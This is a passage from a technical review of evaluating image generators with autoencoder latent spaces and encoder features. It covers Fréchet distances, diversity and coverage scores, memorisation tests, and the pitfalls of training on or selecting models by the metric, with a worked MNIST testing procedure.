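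Woodland and colleagues highlight SwAV, whose Fréchet distance had a correlation of 0.475 with expert ratings across the 16 generators. They call this significant, but the p-value of 0.064 is above their threshold of 0.05. The result is still surprising because SwAV did relatively poorly on ordinary photographs, and it is a reason not to assume that the best encoder for one kind of image is the best for another.

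These results show that medical training data alone don't make an encoder better. They apply to autoencoders only indirectly, because the medical networks were classifiers. Woodland and colleagues suggest that a network trained to detect disease may concentrate on small regions and be poorly suited to evaluating the whole image. An autoencoder trained on the same scans would have to reconstruct the whole image, so it shouldn't have that problem, but it could lose a small tumour because the tumour covers few pixels.

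Researchers usually train an evaluation autoencoder on the same data as the generator. The study also discusses encoders trained this way but did not test any, because they are often private and differ from paper to paper. Another objection in the study is that a generator's developers would in effect be creating the metric used to evaluate it.

In *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation*, Chalcroft (2026) generated small chest X-rays with many combinations of autoencoders and generators. The main measure was a Fréchet distance on 192 features from an early layer of Inception. For six of the combinations, Chalcroft also computed the distance using features from a classifier trained to recognise diseases in the same X-ray collection.

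The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.71, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With six systems, swapping the first and third and the fifth and sixth, for example, would give this value. The p-value was 0.14, so the agreement could be due to chance. Chalcroft therefore treats the check as support for coarse differences only.

Features from two layers of the same network can rank models differently. Chalcroft compared three autoencoders that differed only in how they rounded their codes, pairing each with the generator MaskGIT. One autoencoder scored best on early-layer features and another on standard FID, which uses a later layer. With the generator D3PM, both layers gave the same ranking.

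### Conclusions that survive a change of encoder

Some findings don't depend much on the encoder. In *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (February 2026), Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov asked whether generated images are as varied as real ones. They compared equal numbers of each because larger sets tend to have higher Vendi scores, even when they come from the same distribution. They proved that the expected logarithm of the score never falls as samples are added.

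The real data were at least as diverse as the generated data with all four encoders tested: DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, CLIP and Inception. The result also held when the formula for the similarity between two images changed. None of the encoders is an autoencoder, and they aren't fully independent, since two come from the same family. But they were trained on three different tasks, so the gap in diversity is unlikely to be specific to one training task.

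The ranking of the generators is much less certain. The table gives the results for ImageNet with DINOv2 features. RKE is another measure of the effective number of distinct samples, equal to 1 divided by the average squared similarity of two samples.

| | Recall | Coverage score | RKE | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | – | – | 36.8 | 2,534 |
| ADM | 0.79 | 0.89 | 29.7 | 2,280 |
| RQ-Transformer | 0.76 | 0.59 | 29.2 | 2,214 |
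| StyleGAN-XL | 0.74 | 0.96 | 31.3 | 2,210 |
| GigaGAN | 0.74 | 0.70 | 30.6 | 2,174 |
| LDM | 0.76 | 0.93 | 34.1 | 2,155 |
| BigGAN | 0.44 | 0.57 | 26.9 | 1,655 |

ADM ranks first on recall and the Vendi score, StyleGAN-XL on the coverage score, and LDM on RKE. Every column uses the same encoder, so these disagreements come from the statistics alone, and changing the encoder could only add to them. But BigGAN is the least diverse on all four scores, and the real data score well above every generator on the two that can be computed for them.

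Changing the encoder has much the same effect as stretching the latent axes in the earlier example. A generator that lacks many kinds of variety will probably score badly with any reasonable encoder, but the ranking of two generators that lack different kinds may reverse.

In Stein and colleagues' comparison, the guided model's images varied less within classes than the ordinary model's with every encoder. But when they computed the Vendi score for all classes together, the guided model scored higher with almost every encoder. People could see that its images of each class were less varied, so the higher score was misleading. The statistic measured the wrong thing, and agreement between encoders couldn't correct that.

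Farnia and colleagues also trained StyleGAN-XL on all of ImageNet, on half of it and on a tenth. The Vendi score fell from 2,203 to 1,432 and then to 255, and recall fell from 0.74 to 0.59 and then to 0.42. The coverage score barely changed, from 0.96 to 0.94 and then to 0.93. The generator may still have produced images near most real ones while concentrating heavily on a few kinds, or the coverage score may have been too close to its maximum to reflect the loss. The Vendi score also fell with CLIP features, so its decline doesn't depend on DINOv2.

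### Human ratings of diversity

None of these image studies asked people to rate diversity directly, but a text study did, and it shows how much the encoder affects a diversity score's agreement with such ratings. *PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, October 2026) introduced a score that links all the codes with the shortest possible tree, adds up the squared lengths of its branches and divides the total by four. The study tested the score on sets of ten responses to the same prompt, which people had rated for diversity on a five-point scale.

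In the story-completion task, 118 of the 203 sets contained exact duplicates. The number of different responses in each set, which can be counted without an encoder, had a correlation of 0.817 with the human ratings. An exact copy adds nothing to the length of the tree, so PLDiv is insensitive to how often a response is repeated, and it did worse than other scores on this task. Ba and colleagues then looked only at the 85 sets in which all ten responses were different. The table shows the correlations with human ratings for five text encoders.

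| Encoder | PLDiv | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.626 | 0.593 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.613 | 0.585 |
| BERT-large | 0.590 | 0.572 |
| MiniLM | 0.590 | 0.562 |
| MPNet | 0.549 | 0.541 |

Switching encoders changed PLDiv's correlation with the ratings by up to 0.077, while switching from PLDiv to the Vendi score changed it by at most 0.033. Qwen3-4B did best and MPNet did worst with all four scores in the study. The larger Qwen model was no better than the smaller one. With 85 sets, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, so the order of the encoders could easily change with new stories. The best combination of encoder and score accounts for only about 39% of the variation in the ratings.

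## When the generator shares the latent space or is trained on the metric

In most of the tests so far, the evaluation encoder was not used to build the generator. But many image generators contain their own autoencoder, and their developers can compare codes in its latent space without training anything new.

Researchers call such a generator a latent diffusion model. Its developers first train an autoencoder on real images and freeze it. They then encode the training images and use the codes to train a second network, which learns to turn random noise into a plausible code, usually over many small steps. The autoencoder's decoder turns that code into an image. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels from almost 200,000 numbers to 4,096, so generating codes takes much less computation than generating pixels.

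When the generator shares the autoencoder's latent space, one can compare its codes directly with the encoder's codes for real images, without decoding the generated codes and encoding the resulting images. *AudioGAR* (2026) does this for audio generators, using the Fréchet distance.

When the generator produces codes in the autoencoder's latent space, the decoder computes the generated images from those codes. If the generated codes have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, the generated images have exactly the same distribution as the autoencoder's reconstructions of real images, though they may still lack whatever the autoencoder can't rebuild. Normally the encoder computes the codes from the data, so matching codes don't guarantee matching data. A large distance is harder to interpret when the generator shares the latent space, because the decoder may turn quite different codes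 into nearly the same image.

### Generators built on different autoencoders

Comparing codes directly works only for generators that use the same autoencoder. Codes from two autoencoders can differ in length and scale, and a generator that produces pixels has no codes. Researchers who compare autoencoders therefore tend to score the final images in some other feature space. *KVAE-3.0* (2026) trained a separate text-to-image generator on each of three autoencoders and computed Fréchet distances on CLIP features. *DiffusionBench* (2026) applied one generator design and training recipe to many autoencoders and to pixels.

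Comparing all these generators in a single latent space requires re-encoding their images with one autoencoder. This may favour the generator built on that autoencoder, because it was trained to reproduce the distribution of those codes. Its images also come from the matching decoder, so re-encoding should give codes close to the ones it generated. Images from other generators may contain small traces of a different decoder, which could shift their codes. This expectation comes from reasoning rather than experiment. A proper test would need generators of similar quality built on different autoencoders, each scored in each autoencoder's latent space.

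*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for 23 existing generator set-ups in six feature spaces. RAE-XL, whose autoencoder uses DINOv2 as its encoder, had the smallest Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features but ranked only 19th on features from the classifier ConvNeXt. This hints that the shared encoder lowered its DINOv2 distance. But RAE-XL also ranked first on features from SigLIP2, a network trained on images and text that isn't its encoder, so it may simply be good at what both networks detect.

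### Latent distance and image quality within one family

In *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models*, Fang, Shu and colleagues (2026) tested the direct comparison on iMF, a family of generators that produce a code in one step and use Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. The Fréchet distance between generated codes and encoder codes was 103.64 for the smallest model, iMF-B/2, and 91.55 for the largest, iMF-XL/2. Across three model sizes, models with a smaller latent distance always had a better FID, with or without guidance.

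Agreement on the order of three models is weak evidence, because two unrelated measures would agree one time in six by chance. The comparison also left out a fourth size, iMF-L/2, which would have been a harder test. Without guidance, iMF-L/2 had an FID of 9.28, slightly better than the 9.78 of the larger iMF-XL/2, so a latent distance that merely improved with model size would have ranked these two in the opposite order from FID.

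Fang and colleagues also looked for the straight line through the latent space along which the generated and real codes differ most, then did the same with the decoder's intermediate outputs. The two sets separated better at deeper stages of the decoder. At the deepest stage they examined, a random generated example and a random real one fell in the expected order 99.9% of the time. The decoder receives only the codes, so the difference must already have been in them, in a form that a single straight line doesn't reveal. The latent Fréchet distance uses only means and covariances, so it could miss much of the difference too.

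In a further experiment, Fang and colleagues improved image quality without changing the latent distance. They froze the encoder and the generator and retrained only the decoder, using codes that the generator had partly altered. The FID of iMF-B/2 without guidance fell from 16.58 to 12.21, while the latent distance stayed the same because the generated codes had not changed. With a retrained decoder, the medium-sized model had an FID of 9.52, about the same as the largest model with the original decoder, although the medium-sized model's codes were farther from the real ones.

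### A bound in one direction

The same study derives an inequality that links the two distances. Generation FID compares generated images with real ones, and reconstruction FID compares the autoencoder's reconstructions with real images. Let L be the most by which the decoder and Inception together can stretch the distance between two codes. Then

√(generation FID) ≤ √(reconstruction FID) + L · √(latent Fréchet distance)

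The square roots turn squared distances into ordinary ones, which obey the triangle inequality. The distance from the real images to the generated ones is therefore at most the distance from the real images to the reconstructions plus the distance from the reconstructions to the generated images. The reconstructions and the generated images come from the same decoder and differ only in the codes it received, so the second distance is at most L times the distance between the two sets of codes.

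That last step needs the full 2-Wasserstein distance between the codes, so the proof assumes that both sets of codes are Gaussian. Without this assumption, the inequality can fail. In the earlier example, the real codes were −2, 0 and 2, the generated codes were −1 and 1, and the Fréchet distance was 0. Suppose that reconstruction is perfect and that the decoder and feature extractor together map each code z to its absolute value, |z|, which never increases the distance between two codes. The bound then requires the generation FID to be 0. But the real features are 0 three quarters of the time and 2 otherwise, with mean 0.5 and variance 0.75, while the generated features are always 1, so the generation FID is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.

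Even for Gaussian codes, the bound gives only an upper limit on FID, so a large latent distance doesn't imply a bad FID. Fang and colleagues also say that reducing the latent distance need not reduce FID. The limit is probably loose. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder has a reconstruction FID of 0.73, and iMF-XL/2 has a latent distance of 91.55. Even if L were only 1, the upper limit on iMF-XL/2's FID would be about 109, while its actual FID is under 10.

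### Good reconstruction doesn't predict good generation

If latent distances can't be compared across autoencoders, reconstruction quality doesn't seem to be a good alternative basis for choosing one. Fang and colleagues paired 13 autoencoders with generators of the same design, SiT-XL, and found a rank correlation of −0.34 between reconstruction FID and generation FID. With 13 cases, chance could easily produce that value, so the result suggests there is no useful positive relation, but is weak evidence of a negative one. The autoencoder from the FLUX image generator had a lower reconstruction FID than DM-VAE (0.16 against 0.72) but a much higher generation FID (34.06 against 4.65). *LDM-is-AE* (2026) also reports that the two scores moved in opposite directions across the autoencoders it compared.

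Fang and colleagues explain that the decoder receives codes from the encoder during reconstruction but from the generator during generation. To study the cases in between, they add noise to the codes of real images, remove it with the generator, decode the results, and compute FID against the original images. This procedure is ordinary reconstruction when no noise is added and ordinary generation at 100% noise, where nothing of the original code remains.

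The rank correlation with generation FID was 0.00 at 10% noise, 0.66 at 50% and 0.99 at 80%. A high correlation is expected at 80% noise because the measure then repeats most of the generation procedure. In a timing test with a 250-step generator, 80% noise required 202 steps and 82% of the computing time. The measure can save some time and show where during generation the images deteriorate, but it is not independent evidence about the generator. It also has FID's weaknesses as a measure of coverage.

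### Training on the Fréchet distance itself

A generator that shares its autoencoder with the metric is still trained on a somewhat different objective from the metric itself. Yang and colleagues removed that difference by using the Fréchet distance as the training loss.

A reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images, but one training step can handle only about a thousand. The method therefore keeps running averages of the statistics of recently generated images. Each new batch updates the averages, and the training step adjusts the generator only through that batch. With each batch alone, the FID of a small generator, pMF-B, worsened from 3.31 to 3.84. With running averages, it fell to 0.81. The largest models in three families reached 0.72.

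These scores use the ImageNet training set as the reference. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set have an FID of 1.68 against it, so by FID the generated images resemble the training photographs more closely than other real photographs do. The generators were trained to match the training set's means and covariances, which FID compares.

People disagreed with the ranking. In 2,929 votes, 17 participants compared pairs of three-by-three grids of images from the same class and chose the grid with better visual fidelity. They preferred real photographs to the strongest generator. The generators had trained on three feature spaces at once and had FIDs of 0.75 to 0.77. Participants preferred them to the versions without this training, so the improvement was partly real.

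The votes concerned fidelity, and nine images can't show whether a generator omits some kinds of image altogether. Recall, which is meant to detect such omissions, rose from 0.59 to 0.68 for that strongest generator, slightly above the 0.66 of the validation photographs. The rise may reflect better coverage, but it also means that recall, like FID, left no room for improvement relative to real photographs.

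### What happens in the other feature spaces

Yang and colleagues then trained pMF-B in one feature space at a time and scored it in several. Raw Fréchet distances aren't comparable across encoders. For the validation photographs, the distance from the training set is 14.19 with DINOv2 and 0.04 with a masked autoencoder. They therefore divide by it:

ratio = FD(generated, training) / FD(validation, training)

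A ratio of 1 means the generated images are as far from the training set as the validation photographs. A ratio of 2 is more accurately described as about 1.4 times as far, because the Fréchet distance is in squared units, though Yang and colleagues describe it as twice as far.

| Feature space used in training | Inception ratio | DINOv2 ratio | Masked autoencoder ratio | CLIP ratio | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
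| None (original pMF-B) | 1.98 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 23.30 | 3.31 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 21.07 | 0.81 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 15.83 | 4.89 |
| Masked autoencoder | 3.83 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 13.19 | 6.42 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and masked autoencoder | 0.56 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 9.81 | 0.94 |

Training in the masked autoencoder's space lowered the ratio measured in that space from 13.81 to 1.11, almost level with real photographs. The DINOv2 and CLIP ratios also improved a great deal, but were still 5.30 and 13.19. FID almost doubled, though this doesn't mean that the images got worse, since Yang and colleagues judged that they had better object structure than those of the model with the lowest FID. Success in one space is only loosely tied to success in another, so the masked autoencoder ratio alone would overstate how closely the generator had reproduced the data.

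To depend less on any one encoder, they average the ratio over six: Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, the masked autoencoder, SigLIP2 and CLIP. The original pMF-B scores 13.70 on this average. Training on Inception alone lowers it to 10.81, and training on three encoders at once lowers it to 4.20. For another small generator, JiT-B, training on Inception improves FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but worsens the average from 15.65 to 22.48.

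Encoders with larger ratios have more influence on the average. For the original pMF-B, SigLIP2 and CLIP have by far the largest ratios and together make up two thirds of the total. A ratio below 1 in one space can also offset a failure in another, and all six ratios miss any differences that the Fréchet distance can't detect. Yang and colleagues call the average a more robust automatic metric than FID, but not a replacement for human judgement.

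### Matching codes in the generator's own latent space

In the experiments above, generators were trained on features of finished images. *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (Van Assel, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to using an autoencoder metric. Its generator produces codes for Stable Diffusion's autoencoder in one step. Training pairs each batch of generated codes with real codes so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, then moves the generated codes towards their partners. The distance can be measured between the raw codes or between features that another network computes from them.

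| Features used for matching | FID | Fréchet distance between codes | Fréchet distance on CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw codes) | 134.56 | 179.80 | 195.85 |
| Imitation of Inception | 4.88 | 510.26 | 78.19 |
| Imitation of DINOv3 | 3.60 | 129.31 | 17.07 |
| Masked autoencoder | 3.46 | 127.34 | 31.02 |

Matching raw codes didn't even produce the smallest distance between codes. With raw codes, the program often paired images of different classes, and the pairings varied from batch to batch. Van Assel and colleagues attribute most of the advantage of the better features to more stable pairings, but add that the features also need to group images by content. Stability can't be the whole explanation, because by their measure the pairings from DINOv3 features were hardly more stable than those from raw codes (0.191 against 0.194, where lower is better).

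The first two rows show that latent distance can rank generators wrongly. The generator trained on raw codes has a much smaller latent distance than the one trained on imitated Inception features (179.80 against 510.26), but it is far worse by FID and also by CLIP, which was not used to train either model.

The model trained on Inception features, which FID also uses, had an FID of 4.88. This was better than the 6.66 of a model trained with another masked autoencoder, but its images looked substantially worse. It also had the lowest coverage score of all the models that used learned features, whether the researchers computed the score with CLIP or DINOv2.

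### Noise that improves the score

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed the weakness more simply. They froze pMF-B and learned a single noise pattern to add to every image it produced, solely to lower FID. The noise was plainly visible and made the images look worse, yet FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56. Replacing pMF-B with pMF-L, a model more than three times its size, improves FID only to 2.72.

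The same thing can happen gradually during training. When Gao and colleagues trained JiT-B on Inception features, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000 while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%, so tracking only FID would have shown steady progress.

They add an encoder that changes along with the generator, and alternate between two training steps. In the first, the generator learns to reduce the Fréchet distance on the features of several frozen encoders and the added one. In the second, the generator stays fixed while the added encoder learns to increase the distance between real and generated features. The added encoder keeps adapting to detect the remaining differences, so the same ones can't go undetected permanently. This resembles GAN training, except that the second network supplies features for a Fréchet distance instead of scoring each image.

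The encoder could multiply all its features by a constant c, which would multiply the Fréchet distance by c² without adding information. Gao and colleagues prevent this by whitening the features, as one can also do with an autoencoder's codes. Without whitening, FID worsened to 10.69.

With whitening, JiT-B's FID improved to 0.79, from 1.00 when training on the frozen encoders alone. Its average ratio on three encoders not used in training (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP) fell from 8.45 to 6.03. Freezing the added encoder instead raised FID to 1.62 and the held-out average to 8.71, so the benefit came from letting the encoder change. The gain was much smaller for the strongest generator tested, from 2.69 to 2.50, where real photographs score 1. The method also doesn't provide a better evaluation metric, because the scale of the scores changes as the encoder changes during training.

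### When the metric only selects models

Most developers don't train on their evaluation metric, but they often use it to choose checkpoints and settings. They save a generator at many points during training and keep the version with the best score, or they try several guidance strengths and report the best result. Van Assel and colleagues chose the guidance strength separately for each model after training. For their test with human participants, Yang and colleagues ran every generator at the settings that gave its best FID. iMF's developers chose three guidance settings by a fine search, and Fang and colleagues repeated the search after retraining the decoder.

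Choosing among finished models exploits a metric's errors much less than training on the metric does, because selection can only pick from existing models and can't invent a noise pattern that fools Inception. But it still favours candidates that the metric happens to overrate. Suppose a score is the sum of a candidate's true quality and an independent error, both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 20 candidates will, on average, score 2.64 units higher than a typical one, but only half of that lead, 1.32 units, will come from better quality.

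Fresh samples remove only the part of this error that comes from a lucky draw. A candidate that won because the encoder doesn't detect its faults will score just as well on another 10,000 images. In the earlier linear example, selection by latent distance would choose generator A over the better generator B every time.

A developer who has selected a model by a latent distance therefore needs to evaluate it with a measure that didn't influence the choice. For a latent diffusion model selected this way, that rules out the generator's own autoencoder. Retraining the same autoencoder from another random seed helps with quirks of geometry particular to one training run, but both versions will tend to discard the same small or rare details. An encoder trained on a different task is a stronger check. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) applies this separation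 to training, using three encoders in the loss and reporting the average ratio over three others. The same split works for selection, as long as nobody then uses the held-out encoders to choose again.

Changing the encoder won't help if the statistic is at fault. Vashist and colleagues found that IMM, run with four steps, had a better Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features than DiT-XL/2, run with 50. On the same features, DiT-XL/2 had better Chamfer distances for both fidelity (62.20 against 67.01) and coverage (54.82 against 55.63). The difference in coverage is small, but someone choosing by Fréchet distance would not have known that IMM might be worse on both.

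Studies can sometimes avoid selecting on the metric entirely. *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (2026) trained one diffusion model for each autoencoder it compared and evaluated them at a fixed point for each dataset, after 375 passes through the data for CT scans and 400 for X-rays. In this main comparison, no model or saved version was chosen for its evaluation score. Some models might have scored better at another point, but none gained an advantage from having more chances at a high score by luck.

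## How to test an autoencoder metric before relying on it

Tests that take fairly little work can expose most of the faults described so far, and they are most useful when run before anyone has seen the generators' scores. Suppose we want to know which of two generators of handwritten digits, A and B, covers the real digits better. We have the 70,000 images in MNIST and an autoencoder with a 16-number code. The results below for A and B are illustrative, but the expected values for real digits come from formulas.

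### Splitting the real data

We use 50,000 images to train the autoencoder and both generators. Another 10,000 form the reference set, and the last 10,000 are a held-out baseline. Each generator produces 10,000 samples.

The reference set must not overlap with the autoencoder's training data, because an overfitted encoder may encode its training images differently from new ones. Suppose the codes of training images have a standard deviation of 1 on each of 16 independent axes, while the codes of new images have a standard deviation of 0.9. If the reference set consisted of training images, a perfect generator of new digits would have a Fréchet distance of 16 × 0.1² = 0.16, while a generator that copied the training images would have a distance of 0.

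Related samples also need to go into the same part. For example, each writer's digits should stay together because they look alike. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026), in *M3-Score*, had a related problem with brain scans. When they picked reference scans in filename order, their two sets of real scans came from different sites, and their metric detected a difference between them. They avoided this by drawing one scan from each of 500 randomly ordered patients.

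We then score the held-out digits as if a generator had produced them. The result is the target for A and B, because even two sets of real digits have a distance above 0. For whitened Gaussian codes of 16 numbers, two sets of 10,000 have an average Fréchet distance of about 0.017. The expected coverage score, with k = 5, is 0.969. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of baseline and repeats each comparison on ten random subsets to show how much the score varies.

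| | Fréchet distance | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out real digits (expected) | 0.017 | 0.97 |
| Generator A (illustrative) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Generator B (illustrative) | 0.08 | 0.97 |

A is closer to the real data by Fréchet distance, but B has the better coverage score, which equals that of real digits. A score clearly better than the baseline would be suspicious, as it was for the gesture system that reused real recordings.

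### Removing a known kind of digit

Next we check whether the metric responds when part of the data is missing. We take the held-out real digits, remove the sevens in steps, and compute the score after each step. As a control, we remove the same number of digits at random. Naeem and colleagues also tested their scores by dropping known modes, but we need to repeat the test for each new encoder.

The table shows the coverage scores we would expect if a tenth of the digits are sevens and the encoder separates them well from the other digits. If a share r of the sevens remains, a real seven is uncovered with probability about 1/(1 + r)⁵.

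| Sevens remaining | Coverage score, all digits | Coverage score, sevens only | All digits, after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| 50% | 0.959 | 0.868 | 0.965 |
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.379 | 0.961 |
| 0% | 0.872 | 0 | 0.960 |

If the actual score for the sevens falls much less than this, the encoder is probably mixing them with other digits. The overall score is a poor guide until most of the sevens are gone, so it helps to compute the score for each group separately.

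This matters even more for rare groups, such as sevens written with a bar through the stem. If these make up 1% of the digits, removing all of them lowers the overall score only from 0.969 to 0.959, but the score for the 100 barred sevens in the reference set should fall to about 0. If it stays near 0.97, the metric can't detect that barred sevens are missing, so it can't show whether A or B produces them. Someone has to find and label the barred sevens, but only once.

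In a similar test with generated images, Bischoff and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs with a diffusion model's images from between 10 and 1,000 classes. The control was images drawn at random from all the classes. On Inception features, FID and three other distances got worse when only a few classes were present. But with about 800 classes, the scores were comparable to the control's, so a generator that omitted a fifth of the classes might have gone undetected.

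The same procedure works for attributes such as slant or stroke width. The score should also stay nearly the same after a change that shouldn't matter. For images, Räisä and colleagues give small shifts and rotations as examples. Setting exact criteria for passing in advance makes it harder to excuse a disappointing result.

### Retraining the autoencoder

Räisä and colleagues point out that every choice about a network's design and training becomes a setting of the metric, unless there is a widely used standard. There is no standard autoencoder for digits, so we train 15, with five random seeds for each of three code lengths. Training several is also useful because distances between codes varied from one model to the next in the experiment with 30 retrained models.

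Each autoencoder needs its own whitening and its own baseline. The expected baseline rises with code length.

| Code length | Expected Fréchet distance between real sets | Autoencoders that place A closer than B (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.005 | 5 of 5 |
| 16 | 0.017 | 3 of 5 |
| 32 | 0.059 | 1 of 5 |

The ranking in these results depends on the code length, and we should report that instead of picking the length that gives the clearest answer. Perhaps B draws its strokes slightly too thick, which changes many pixels and affects even a short code, while A makes mistakes in small details that only longer codes record.

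Code length is often chosen arbitrarily in other fields too. *A Standardized Framework For Evaluating Gene Expression Generative Models* (2026) surveyed 12 methods and found that they used anywhere from 30 to 100 principal components for comparisons, a number that affects how sensitive the distances are.

If all 15 autoencoders had ranked A and B the same way, the ranking would probably not be an accident of one training run. They could still all fail to capture the same features of the data.

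### Looking at the uncovered digits

Computing the coverage score also produces a list of the reference digits that have no generated code in their neighbourhood. Even a perfect generator leaves about 310 of the 10,000 digits uncovered by chance, so a list from one batch of samples contains many false alarms. Generating three batches of 10,000, with neighbourhoods kept the same size, removes most of them, because a perfect generator would leave only about 10 digits uncovered by all three.

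Suppose 210 reference images are not covered by any of A's three batches, and 70 of them are barred sevens. The reference set has only 100 barred sevens, so A must produce very few of them. The overall coverage score of 0.95 did not show what was missing.

Comparing the original images with their reconstructions helps. If an uncovered sample is a seven with a bar through it and the reconstruction lacks the bar, the code may not contain the bar, and the sample may be uncovered for some other reason. Covered samples with poor reconstructions are also worth checking, because the generated sample nearby may share the real sample's code but not its appearance.

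### Copies of the training data

Model B's coverage score of 0.97 could mean that it has learned the full variety of the digits, or that it stores its 50,000 training images and returns slightly thickened copies. The training images are real digits, so copies of them fall near the reference digits about as often as new real digits do, even when the reference set is separate from the training set.

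FID can reward a model for copying its training data. In *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2020), a stored training set had an FID of 0.51 against the training images and 5.63 against unseen test images, while a GAN had 38.6 against both (lower is better). *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) reports that memorisation was highly correlated with good FID and Inception scores in a competition with more than 11,000 submissions. *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026) reports that both FID and maximum mean discrepancy improved as the number of duplicates among generated MRI scans increased.

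The held-out digits make it possible to detect copying. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, measure the distance d from each generated and each held-out sample to the nearest training sample. They then estimate

Δ = probability that d(generated) > d(held-out)

A generator that has learned the distribution should have Δ ≈ 1/2. A value well below that means its samples are closer to the training data than new real samples are. With 10,000 samples in each set, chance variation in Δ has a standard deviation of about 0.004. If generator A has a Δ of 0.58 and generator B has a Δ of 0.04, B is almost certainly copying the training data.

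Meehan and colleagues tested this on MNIST in an autoencoder's 64-dimensional latent space. A generator can copy some kinds of digit and draw others badly, and the two faults may cancel in Δ, so the researchers divided the latent space into regions by clustering and tested each one separately. When the generator was a variational autoencoder, one region had a score of −8.54 standard deviations, a strong sign of copying, and another had +3.30, a sign that the samples were too far from the training data.

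The test can still miss copying if the clusters don't match the places where it occurs, as *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) points out. It also needs plenty of held-out data. With 50 test images for each ImageNet class, Meehan and colleagues could use only three clusters per class.

In *Beyond Realism*, Simionescu and Costa (2026) detect copying without measuring distances to the training data. They train a classifier on real data, add generated samples, and measure how much its performance improves. They then divide this gain by the gain from adding the same number of new real samples. The ratio fell as they replaced more of the generated data with training copies, even though real and generated samples became more thoroughly mixed. A low ratio doesn't prove copying, however. The ratio is also of limited use for digits, because a good classifier may gain almost nothing from more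 real data, which makes the denominator close to zero.

### Three scores for brain scans

M3-Score, the metric in Nishankar and colleagues' study, reports fidelity, memorisation and coverage separately. Its encoder is not an autoencoder but RadioDINO, a network trained without labels on RadImageNet, the same collection of scans that Woodland and colleagues' medical classifiers had learned from. The three scores use features from different depths of the network:

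- **Fidelity** is a maximum mean discrepancy on features from the last of 12 layers.
- **Memorisation** is the share of generated images that are closer to a real image than real images typically are to their nearest real neighbour. It uses the ninth layer.
- **Coverage** is the usual coverage score with k = 5, on the fourth layer.

The researchers compared several sets of 500 images with scans of 500 patients. For the last row, they replaced half of the diffusion model's images with near-copies of real scans.

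| Images | Fidelity distance | Memorisation | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans of other patients | 0 | 0.478 | 0.970 |
| Diffusion model | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.384 |
| Weaker diffusion model | 0.216 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Diffusion model, half replaced by near-copies | 0.017 | 0.506 | 0.982 |

The diffusion model's images were fairly close to the real scans overall but covered only 38% of them. The abstract mistakenly attributes this result to the held-out real scans. Replacing 10% of the images with near-copies raised coverage to 67.4%.

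The study treats a lower memorisation score as better, but new real scans score 0.478. The diffusion model's 0.010 therefore shows that nearly all its images are unusually far from the reference scans, which is not a sign of quality. The score also barely separates a set that is half near-copies (0.506) from scans of new patients. Comparing the full distributions of nearest-neighbour distances would probably separate them, because the near-copies are almost no distance from their originals. Ideally, the comparison would use patients the generator had never seen, but the diffusion model was trained on scans from all the patients.

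Nishankar and colleagues tested how the metrics respond to mode dropping by discarding up to 80% of the generated images at random. Coverage fell from 0.384 to 0.152, while recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308. The rise is a problem for recall. But because the experiment didn't remove a particular kind of image, it is equivalent to the random control in the digit example and doesn't show whether the coverage score would reveal a missing type of tumour.

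The medical encoder had advantages. Distance from the average real scan separated real scans from the diffusion model's images much better with RadioDINO features than with Inception features (an AUC of 0.819 against 0.555, where 0.5 is chance). Strong noise inside a tumour also changed the fidelity score 1.4 to 1.8 times as much as the same noise in healthy tissue. However, real scans with a black square over the centre had a fidelity distance of 0.044, better than the 0.073 of the diffusion model's intact images. This is worrying for a measure of fidelity, although the researchers regard it as robustness to artefacts.

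### A fresh classifier

The latent-space scores for A and B all miss whatever the autoencoders discard. A classifier two-sample test avoids this by training a new classifier on the images themselves. We mix equal numbers of real and generated digits, train the classifier to separate them, and measure its accuracy on digits it hasn't seen. An accuracy of 0.5 means the classifier found no usable difference, and 1.0 means it separated them perfectly. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) notes that such a classifier learns its own representation of the data during the test.

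An accuracy near 0.5 can also mean that the classifier is poor. Bischoff and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians. The best possible classifier would have distinguished the data from the fitted Gaussian's samples with an accuracy of 0.65, but their neural network reached only about 0.5 when it had too few samples or too few hidden units. A developer could therefore make a generative model look good by putting little effort into the classifier.

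The opposite problem is common with images. Bischoff and colleagues modelled the handwritten 1s in MNIST with a single Gaussian and with a mixture of 20 Gaussians. The mixture's digits looked better, but a classifier separated each set from real digits with an accuracy of 1.0, so the test couldn't rank the two models. A faint artefact in every generated image would be enough to produce this result, however well the model covered the real data.

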